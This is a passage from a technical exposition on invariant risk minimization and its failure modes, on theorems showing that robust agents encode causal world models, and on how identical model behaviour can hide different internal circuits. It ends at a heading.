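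Finding the best classifier for every candidate Φ means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ produces the prediction itself and w shrinks to a single number that multiplies it and stays at 1. Training then minimises

the sum over training environments e of: R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)².

The slope is the rate at which the loss in environment e changes when every prediction grows by the same small proportion. If it is zero, scaling the predictions up or down would not lower the loss there. In the colour example, a network might always predict 0.7 in the direction of the colour. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope is −0.07 in the first environment, where the predictions are too close to zero, and +0.07 in the second, where they are too far from it. The developer chooses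 λ, the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

### Digits with misleading colours

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a two-class task made from images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 25%, so a classifier that recognises every digit correctly can match only 75% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green, and the colour agreed with the final label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicted the label better than shape in training but was misleading at test.

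| Classifier | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Best possible invariant classifier (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a network that mostly relied on colour. IRMv1 was about 17 points less accurate than that network in training and about 50 points more accurate at test, where it was still 8 points below the best possible invariant classifier.

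The comparison gave IRMv1 an advantage, however. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original researchers chose IRMv1's settings by their accuracy in all three environments, including the test environment, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But the network that did best on the IRMv1 objective in the training environments did notably worse at test than a predictor that returns 0 for every image. IRMv1 could produce good networks, but Kamath and colleagues could not identify them from the training data.

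### Fewer environments than spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments the method needs. In their model, each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and d spurious features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. Each feature equals its strength times the label (+1 or −1), plus normally distributed noise. The learner receives a mixture of all the features and unlimited data from E environments. If the mixture is linear, the best solution uses only the invariant features when E exceeds d, apart from degenerate cases. When E is d or less, the best solution also uses spurious features.

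With only two environments, a combination of spurious features can satisfy the invariance condition. Suppose two spurious features have strengths 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, each with a noise variance of 1. Each feature's strength changes between environments, so the condition excludes either feature alone. But their sum has strength 4 and noise variance 2 in both environments, so the best classifier on the sum is the same in both and satisfies the condition. A third environment with strengths 2 and 1 would exclude the sum, because the sum's strength there is 3.

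A classifier that uses only spurious features can even have a lower loss than one that uses only invariant features. Suppose the only invariant feature has strength 1 and noise variance 1. A classifier that uses it is wrong in about 16% of cases in every environment. A classifier that uses only the sum of the two spurious features is wrong in about 0.2% of cases in both training environments, but in about 99.8% if both spurious relations reverse in a new environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such solutions exist whenever there are at most as many training environments as spurious features, the environments' vectors of spurious-feature strengths are linearly independent, the classes are not too unbalanced, and the combined spurious signal is stronger, relative to its noise, than the invariant one. They expect high-dimensional data to have far more spurious features than environments.

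For non-linear mixtures, they construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on inputs far from that data. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows, and distinguishing it from the invariant predictor could take exponentially many samples. If the spurious relations reverse strongly enough in a distant test environment, its error rate can exceed 97%. Like the lookup table for two-digit sums, it is right on the training inputs and unreliable elsewhere. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training a network would find it.

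### A zero penalty without invariance

Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result concerns the full invariance condition, but IRMv1 enforces only a weaker one. Kamath and colleagues show the difference by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour. In one of their cases, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test. The best predictor under the full condition ignores colour and outputs 0.8 with the same sign as the shape bit. The best predictor with zero IRMv1 penalty also takes its sign from shape, but the size of its output depends on colour: 0.96 when colour agrees with shape and 0.29 when it does not.

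This second predictor has zero penalty because its errors cancel. In the first training environment, the average label in the direction of the shape is 0.95 when the two features agree and 0.38 when they conflict. The predictor is a little too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second, so scaling all its predictions up or down would not help. The same cancellation occurs at every strength of the colour relation. At test, the average label is 0 when the features agree and 0.98 when they conflict, so both predictions are far off, but the slope is still exactly zero.

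| Predictor (half squared error) | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Test: colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Best under the full condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Best with zero penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predictor with zero penalty is worse at test than ordinary training. Adding any number of training environments in which colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time changes nothing, and a larger λ makes the solution depend more on colour. The first three predictors choose the same class on every input, so their confidence gets worse but their accuracy does not. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the image version of this case, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss.

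Limited data cause a further problem. In another two-bit example, shape disagrees with the label in exactly 25% of cases in each of three environments, but the rates in a sample might be 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. The only predictor with exactly zero penalty is then the one that always returns 0. A developer therefore has to choose a moderate λ, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

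One repair, proposed by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, is to also penalise the variance of the loss across environments. In the table, this penalises the predictor with zero slope, whose loss differs between environments, but not the one that ignores colour, whose loss is the same in all of them. They prove that in all two-bit problems of this kind, the two penalties together leave only the predictors that satisfy the full condition. Two penalties are harder to balance than one, so they also propose an algorithm that adjusts the balance during training. They report strong results on six datasets of real-world shifts.

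Equal losses are not a general sign of invariance, though. Even a predictor that uses the right relation has a higher loss in an environment with noisier labels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives conditions under which requiring equal losses recovers the causal coefficients in linear causal systems. Another fix limits how much information the representation can carry. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for handling shifts between data sources, Ahuja and others added this limit in 2021 to reduce failures when the invariant features fully determine the label. The paper calls such techniques only potentially effective.

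### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tests whether methods for handling new environments are useful in realistic conditions. It introduces DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing hyperparameters. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model, because a developer has no data from the environment where the model will be used. Colored MNIST is an example of this selection problem.

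Results on text were similar, according to the summary of earlier studies in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026). Koh and others found no consistent advantage for invariant risk minimization on a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. Dranker and others tested it on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found little benefit when the environments were genres of text, but more when they built the environments to differ in the strength of a known bias. A weak benchmark result may therefore mean that the environments did not vary the spurious relation enough to expose it. Knowing this doesn't help a developer who has only the environments that came with the data.

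### Stable features that the output underuses

Ordinary training may do well partly because it produces good features. Kirichenko and colleagues studied Waterbirds, a set of composite images of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. They trained a network pretrained on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, which was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey images. A network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on normal images and 94% on grey ones. Since the weights were the same in both tests, the network must have been able to recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on its predictions.

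They then replaced only the last layer, which computes the class scores as weighted sums of the features below it, with one fitted to a small set containing equal numbers from every group. They repeated this on CelebA (hair colour in photographs, where almost no blond people are men), MultiNLI (relations between sentences, where negation words often accompany contradictions) and CivilComments (toxic comments, where the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions). Worst-group results improved on all four datasets, while average accuracy fell.

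| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, new last layer | Average, original | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These gains are close to those of the best methods that retrain the whole network with group labels. So the representation still contained the relation between bird and label even where the output was wrong. Similarly, some language models encode the sign of a difference but leave the minus sign out of their answer.

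Some networks do not keep the stable feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and an object that was harder to classify in the bottom half. When each digit always appeared with the same class of object in training, the network scored 0% on images that broke this pairing. A new classifier trained on its features could still identify the bottom object well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. In ImageNet networks, which tend to classify by texture rather than shape, training a new last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on images without normal textures raised it to 81.4%, so the last layer accounts for only part of the reliance on texture.

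### Invariance penalties on language models

Retraining the last layer requires someone to identify examples in which the spurious relation fails, whereas an invariance penalty needs only environments in which the relation's strength differs. Grunenwald and colleagues applied IRMv1 to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and froze the other weights. They introduced misleading cues into three text-classification datasets in three ways: by adding a word that depended on the label, through a hidden common cause, and by selecting which examples to keep. When they used the added word or selection, the cue agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none at test.

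IRMv1 beat ordinary training on the test data by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine combinations, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data that resembled the training data. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the environments. When the environments are the same, the method amounts to ordinary training.

Results were similar for a naturally occurring relation, the one between gender and profession. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two professions apart from biographies, in environments where 99% and 80% of people had the gender typical of their profession, and then tested them with the relation reversed. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8% to only 47%, no better than guessing.

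In film reviews, the name Morgan Freeman was inserted mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name fitted the review and 57.4% when it did not. With a strong penalty, the figures were 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without inserted names fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Names carry meaning from pretraining, which may make them harder to suppress without losing useful information. These results may not hold when fine-tuning changes the whole model, because larger trainable networks have more ways to satisfy the penalty without learning the intended relation.

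*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) adapts the idea to training a smaller language model to reproduce reasoning. It replaces the penalty on each environment with a mask that acts separately on each dimension of the gradient, which sets the direction of the weight update.

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They combined IRMv1 with a second invariance method and tested the detector on 14,996 reasoning traces. It changed its verdict after irrelevant edits 64% less often than the best single competitor. But more than 80% of the instability in such detectors came from random variation between runs rather than from shifts. Combining four runs of an ordinary detector raised its summary score from 0.67 to 0.71, close to the 0.72 of the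 invariance-trained detector. The invariance-trained detector also declined to judge 51% of the traces. Part of the apparent benefit of invariance training may therefore be a reduction in random variation, which researchers can get more easily by averaging runs.

### What the value of the penalty reveals

A large penalty can show that a network is using a relation that varies between environments. If the slope is negative in one training environment and positive in another, as for the network that always predicted 0.7 from colour, the same output means different things in the two. A small penalty is much weaker evidence that the relation is invariant, because a network that returns 0 for every input has zero penalty, as do the sum of two spurious features and the predictor whose errors cancel.

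The penalty depends only on the network's outputs and the labels for the training examples, so two networks with the same outputs on those examples have the same penalty. For example, correct addition and the digit rule both have zero loss and zero penalty on ledgers without carry cascades, so no value of λ favours one over the other.

To find out which relation a network uses, a tester has to intervene on the input, as in the ledger example. Grunenwald and colleagues did this by putting misleading actor names into film reviews. Their result supports a claim of stability for two names, but only on average, because changes in accuracy on positive and negative reviews can partly cancel. The test would be just as informative however the network was trained, with or without an invariance penalty.

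## What adapting to many shifts reveals about a learned causal model

Invariant causal prediction and invariance penalties are methods for finding relations that stay the same when the environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead study behaviour that must change with the environment. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to get a high payoff, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a classifier choosing a label. They prove that if an agent chooses nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of distribution shifts, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally.

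A causal model in this sense consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It therefore predicts what happens when someone intervenes, which generally can't be predicted just from how often values occur together.

"Nearly as well as possible" means with low regret. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, and its regret in an environment is the best policy's average payoff there minus its own. If the best policy earns 0.6 on average and the agent's policy earns 0.5, the regret is 0.1. The agent satisfies a regret bound δ if its regret is at most δ in every environment in the set.

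### A bet that gives away a probability

Take an agent that can bet or abstain. The bet wins 1 if Y = 1 and loses 1 otherwise, and abstaining earns 0. The agent never sees Y, which is 1 with probability p. A tester now sets Y to 0 in a fraction q of cases and tells the agent what q is. The bet wins with probability (1 − q)p, so its average payoff is 2(1 − q)p − 1. This reaches zero at

q = 1 − 1/(2p).

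An optimal agent bets below this point and abstains above it. If a tester gradually raises q and the agent stops betting at q = 0.375, the tester can calculate that p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8 without observing Y. If p were 0.3, the agent would abstain from the start. The tester would then set Y to 1 in a growing fraction of cases, and the agent would begin to bet when that fraction passed 2/7 (about 0.29).

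The same method finds the direction of causal links. Let X be a second variable that the agent doesn't see, with X = 1 in two thirds of cases. In past records, Y = 1 in 90% of cases with X = 1 and in 60% of cases with X = 0, which gives 80% overall. X may influence Y, or Y may influence X. The tester can find out which by setting X to a fixed value and raising q again.

| Causal direction | Stops betting, X left alone | Stops betting, X set to 0 | Stops betting, X set to 1 |
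|---|---|---|---|
| X influences Y | q = 0.375 | q = 0.167 | q = 0.444 |
| Y influences X | q = 0.375 | q = 0.375 | q = 0.375 |

Both rows fit the same records, so an agent needs further data or assumptions to tell which stopping points are right. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to handle new environments involves a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data do not determine the causal direction, no training method can guarantee low regret under all such shifts.

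Their general proof repeats the betting step for every variable that influences the payoff. It starts with the direct influences and holds the other variables fixed, so that the point where the agent changes its action depends on a single unknown probability. It then moves to the causes of the direct influences, where each new switching point depends on one unknown probability and others already found. They also prove the converse, that someone with the causal model can compute the best policy for any shift, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables.

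If the regret bound is above zero, the tester can only narrow p to a range. An agent with δ = 0.1 and p = 0.8 may stop betting anywhere between q = 0.3125 and q = 0.4375, because the wrong action adds little regret near the switching point. A tester who knows δ and sees the agent stop at 0.375 can conclude only that p lies between 0.72 and 0.88. If setting X moved p from 0.78 to 0.82, the two ranges would overlap and the tester could not establish the arrow. Richens and Everitt show that, in general, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered model may lack weak arrows but contains no false ones. The tester can learn almost nothing from a loose bound, since even an agent that never bets has a regret of at most 0.6 when p = 0.8.

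### What the theorem assumes

- The agent's action does not influence the variables that determine its payoff. Labelling a photograph qualifies, but moving objects around a factory does not.
- The best policy depends on the environment. If one policy were best everywhere, the agent could follow it without learning anything about the environment.
- The regret bound holds under all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables, including those the agent cannot see. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or moving an object by a fixed distance. A mixture applies different interventions with stated probabilities, as the tester did with q.
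- The agent receives a description of the shift.
- The tester knows the payoff function and has a list of the variables that includes all their common causes. Each variable has finitely many values.
- The probabilities and payoffs do not conspire to hide a cause. For example, a variable might change only the spread of the payoffs and never their average, and then an agent that maximises the average would never react to it. Such exact coincidences have probability zero if nature draws the numbers from any smooth distribution.

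Richens and Everitt expected their result to hold without the first assumption, that an agent's actions don't change its environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version without that assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They also gave conditions under which observing one robust agent is enough to derive optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

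### Recovering causal structure from simulated agents

To test how much regret the method tolerates, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, X and Y, and an agent with two possible actions. They randomized the probabilities, the payoffs and the direction of the causal arrow between X and Y. The agent took the best action, or picked at random if both actions satisfied the regret bound. Their algorithm's only input was the agent's actions under different interventions.

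The algorithm still identified the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments when the regret bound was 30% of the difference between the two actions' average payoffs before the shift. Guessing the direction would be right about half the time. The error rate seemed to grow more slowly than the regret bound.

The experiment shows that a tester can extract a causal model from an imperfect agent, at least with two variables. It doesn't show that training produces such agents, because the researchers computed the agent's best actions from the true environment instead of training a network to find them.

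### Agents that pursue many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to the charging station, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the depth, n. A world model is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that the agent observes the state fully and that its success probability on every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − failure rate) times that of the best possible agent. They prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of each P, with

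error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − failure rate)) ).

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent and at most about 0.14 for one with a failure rate of one half. So even an unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences.

The proof again works by finding the point where the agent switches goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability P. The tester lets the agent choose between two goals, which are for the door to open at most r times in ten presses or more than r times. An optimal agent pursues whichever is more likely. If it changes from the second goal to the first when r rises from 2 to 3, P must lie between about 0.26 and 0.36. Using more presses narrows the range.

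Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its policy reveals nothing about P. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not that action's probability of success.

They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the goal depth the agent could handle with low average regret. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to those settings and proves that goals built from only two different sub-goals are enough.

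Succeeding at many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many shifts. If X and Y change together at each step, an agent can plan perfectly from the probability of each next pair of values, without knowing whether X influences Y or Y influences X. It needs to know the direction only when someone intervenes on one of them, as in the betting example. Solving many tasks in one environment is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform after a shift.

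### Objections to the word "model"

The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* praises the theorem but calls its agent unnatural, because real agents notice changes through their senses while this one receives the shift as an input. A coauthor of the paper replied in the comments that adapting without this information is strictly harder. An agent that can do it would do just as well if it were told the shift and ignored it, so the theorem covers that agent too. The reply is correct, but the regret bound is harder to satisfy without this information. A bettor who sees nothing and doesn't know q must behave the same way for every q. If it always abstains, its regret is 0.6 at q = 0, and if it always bets, its regret is 1 at q = 1.

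The post also objects that the theorem is about behaviour, while "world model" suggests a part of the agent that represents the world and that the rest of the agent consults. Similarly, economists can reconstruct a utility function from consistent choices between gambles, but this doesn't show that the chooser has one stored anywhere. The bettor's rule "bet while q is below 0.375" carries the same information as p = 0.8, since each can be calculated from the other, yet an agent could consist of nothing but a list of such rules. Richens and Everitt's formal claim is compatible with this, because they call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Richens and colleagues state that their own theorem does not show how an agent uses its world model, or whether it plans with it. Experiments on planetary orbits address the separate question of which law a network has learned.

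The recovered graph also depends on which variables the tester chooses. According to the post, a tester could question the same person or language model about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, or about diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy, and get a different graph each time. Each graph describes the causal beliefs about those variables that the person's or model's choices imply, but neither shows which variables the network itself uses. The same difficulty arose with the digits of the addition network, where invariance could not supply the right variables.

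Richens and colleagues point out that their method, which works from behaviour, needs no access to activations, so it also applies to models with private weights. Probes do need that access, a tester may have to retrain them whenever the weights or the inputs change, and it can be unclear whether the information lies in the network or in the probe. But if an agent knows its environment and plans badly, its behaviour may not show that knowledge, while a probe might find it. Qwen3-8B, for example, encoded the sign of a difference but usually failed to write that sign.

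### Adapting to a shift versus keeping the same accuracy

The theorem may not apply to a model that stays accurate under every shift, because one policy may be best under all of them. For example, 47 + 55 is 102 however often the question occurs, so the same policy is best for every mixture of sums. If the sums came from a shop's ledger, a network's perfect accuracy on them would not be evidence that it had learned anything about the shop.

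A predictor can be equally accurate in every environment and still have high regret. In the example with environments A, B and C, predicting from X1 alone was equally accurate everywhere, but adding X2, with the best weights for each environment, was always more accurate. If the payoff is minus the squared error, the invariant predictor has a regret of 0.5 in A and B and 0.2 in C. Low regret in all three requires different weights in C than in A and B, and therefore some way of detecting that the environment has changed.

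Some systems adapt by training on data from each new environment. The theorem still applies to the resulting policies, but the causal information may come from the new data, so low regret after retraining does not show that the original model had learned the causal relations.

In practice, testers also have far fewer shifts than the theorem requires. If an optimal agent bets at q = 0.3 and abstains at q = 0.4, a tester who tries only those two shifts learns that p is between 0.71 and 0.83. With just q = 0 and q = 0.6, the same pattern shows only that p is at least one half. More variables make complete testing impractical. For each variable in a system of 20 yes-or-no variables, the other 19 have 524,288 possible combinations of values, and the procedure in the proof may need a switching point for each combination. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to encode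 part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish which part.

A tester has to measure the switching points again after fine-tuning. If the bettor switched at q = 0.375 before and switches at q = 0.2 afterwards, and its choices are still close to optimal, the probability implied by its choices has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.63.

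## When identical behaviour hides different mechanisms

As with the bettor, models can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. This matters for stability because two models that agree on every tested input may differ on new ones, and even two that agree on every possible input may differ after further training.

### Equal accuracy before deployment

Developers usually compare models by held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out accuracy. Developers often treat such models as equivalent, but Google Research's summary of that work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*,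 warns that behaviour in deployment can vary even between training runs.

In the two-digit addition example, 9,550 inputs contain no carry cascade. Suppose the developer trains on 5,000 of them and holds out the other 4,550. The lookup table gets every held-out sum wrong. The digit rule gets them all right, as correct addition does, because the held-out sums contain no carry cascade either.

Testing some cascades would distinguish the digit rule from addition. No input can distinguish two models that agree on every input, but fine-tuning can still make their outputs differ. Suppose two tiny networks each multiply their input by two weights, u and v. One has u = 1 and v = 1, and the other has u = 4 and v = 0.25, so both return every input unchanged. A developer fine-tunes each for one step on one example, with input 1 and correct answer 2. If the loss is half the squared error and the step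 size is 0.1, the first network's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, and the second's become 4.025 and 0.65. The first network now multiplies its input by 1.21 and the second by about 2.62.

### Swapping a signal between two runs

Researchers who look inside a network often search for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to carry out a given behaviour. One way to find out what a component contributes is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network that adds two-digit numbers has a neuron that seems to hold the carry from the units column. A researcher can test this in three steps:

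1. Run the network on a base input, 44 + 55. The units digits total 9, so there is no carry, and the network returns 099.
2. Run it on a donor input, 17 + 25, whose units digits do produce a carry, and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run it on 44 + 55 again, but overwrite the neuron with the recorded value and let the later layers finish the computation.

If the neuron holds the carry and the network adds correctly, the later layers add the carry to a tens total of 9, and the answer becomes 109. If the network follows the digit rule, the answer becomes 009, because its hundreds digit does not depend on the carry from the units. Both networks answer 44 + 55 and 17 + 25 correctly, so the swap distinguishes them using only inputs on which their outputs agree.

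The swap also puts the network in a state that no real input produces, since units digits that total 9 never carry. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this kind of experiment, including that replacing activations does not switch on pathways that are dormant in normal use, and that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.

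Switching neurons off is simpler than swapping their values, but it can mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 neurons of a small language model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the preference. The model needed the neurons to be active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information specific to the question.

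A network may spread a signal over several components, so researchers usually swap a set of them. They repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the output that the donor's signal should produce. The size of the circuit is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 90%.

### How much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs

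He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask which claims about a mechanism a finite number of such experiments can establish. They look for a rule that may stop after any trial and assert the claim, and that wrongly asserts a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. The answer depends on one quantity, the information distance D*:

For each way of dividing trials among the available experiments, take the smallest value of Σ w_a · KL(P_a ‖ P′_a) over all mechanisms that make the claim false. D* is the largest of these values over all possible divisions. Here w_a is the share of trials given to experiment a, and P_a and P′_a are the distributions of its results under the model's actual mechanism and the alternative mechanism.

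The sum runs over the experiments a, and w_a is the share of trials given to each. P_a is the distribution of outcomes under the true mechanism, and P′_a is the distribution under a mechanism that makes the claim false. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount one trial adds to the log odds of the true mechanism over the other. D* therefore measures how fast evidence accumulates against the alternative mechanism that is hardest to rule out, if the researcher chooses the best mix of experiments.

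If D* is zero, some mechanism that makes the claim false produces the same results as the true mechanism in every available experiment, or results arbitrarily close to them. A rule that asserts the claim in at most 5% of cases under this rival mechanism must then also assert it in at most 5% of cases under the true one, because the data look the same. More trials do not help, so the researcher needs a different kind of experiment.

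If D* is above zero, a rule that is certain to assert the claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. For α = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so if D* is 0.01 per trial, the rule needs at least about 300 trials on average. He and colleagues prove that an experimenter with no prior knowledge of the mechanism can approach this minimum as α becomes very small.

For example, the claim might be that swapping a particular set of components succeeds more than 90% of the time, so the closest rival has a rate of 90%. If the true rate is 95%, D* is about 0.017 and the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, D* falls to about 0.0006 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. The minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the threshold. In the circuit experiments that He and colleagues ran with α = 0.05, the actual number of trials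 was 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

### Two networks with the same outputs

They also constructed a pair of networks that input-output evidence cannot distinguish at all. The first is recurrent, meaning that signals can return to the units they came from. Each of its four units switches on if an odd number of the other three are on. The units are noisy and follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7% of the time. The input is the state of unit 1, and the tester reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

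In the recurrent network, the starting state of unit 1 reaches the output by three routes, one through each of the other units. The starting state of every other unit reaches it by two routes. Two equal contributions cancel when a unit checks whether an odd number of its inputs are on, so only the input and the noise affect the output. The output matches the input with probability 0.578. The chain has the same probability, since 0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578.

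Any claim that is true of one network and false of the other therefore has D* = 0, as long as the tester only sets the input and reads the output at this delay. Recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. At other delays, the chance that the output is on also differs between the networks, by up to 48 percentage points after one update and 7 points after three, if the tester reads the matching unit of the chain.

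As in this pair, any recurrent network of this type can be matched, for any chosen delay, by a feed-forward network with the same input-output behaviour. A researcher builds it by making a new copy of all the units for each update. A four-unit network run for two updates becomes a feed-forward network of 12 units, counting the starting layer.

Incomplete internal recordings can also fail to distinguish different mechanisms. In a similar network with two unrecorded units, recordings of any length depend on those units only through the product of two numbers, each measuring how far one unit's reliability is above chance. A very reliable unit paired with a less reliable one can therefore produce the same recordings as two moderately reliable units. Directly setting one of the unrecorded units distinguishes the two cases.

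### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Trained networks can behave identically while using different circuits. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to detect whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. With a threshold of 90%, ten networks had a circuit of two units, nineteen had a circuit of three, and one had a circuit of four.

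They then studied six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The donor sentence repeats Mary's name instead, so its right answer is John. A swap succeeds if the model then gives the donor's answer a higher probability than the original one. OpenAI trained the first model. The other five were trained with the same recipe as one another and differ only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training.

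| Model | Accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

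No pair of heads in GPT-2 small succeeds even half the time, which is a large difference from the other models. The seed cannot be the only reason, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately. The five seed models all need two heads at a 90% threshold, but two of them need three at 95%. The threshold also affects the number of interventions needed to establish the count. Showing that two heads are enough at 90% took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343, whose best pair barely passes.

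A circuit can also change while behaviour stays the same. In one of the seed models, the number of heads needed at the 95% threshold rose from two to three and fell back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. The best pair of heads drifted across the threshold, which is a smaller change than one algorithm replacing another, but a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed it.

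Larger models gave similar results. Three Qwen2.5 models recall capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The one with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, and those with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three. Proving that no smaller set of heads suffices takes far more interventions than finding one set that does, because every smaller set has to fail. For the 3-billion-parameter model, 100 interventions were enough to show that three heads suffice, but showing that no pair does took 331,456.

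### Several explanations for one network

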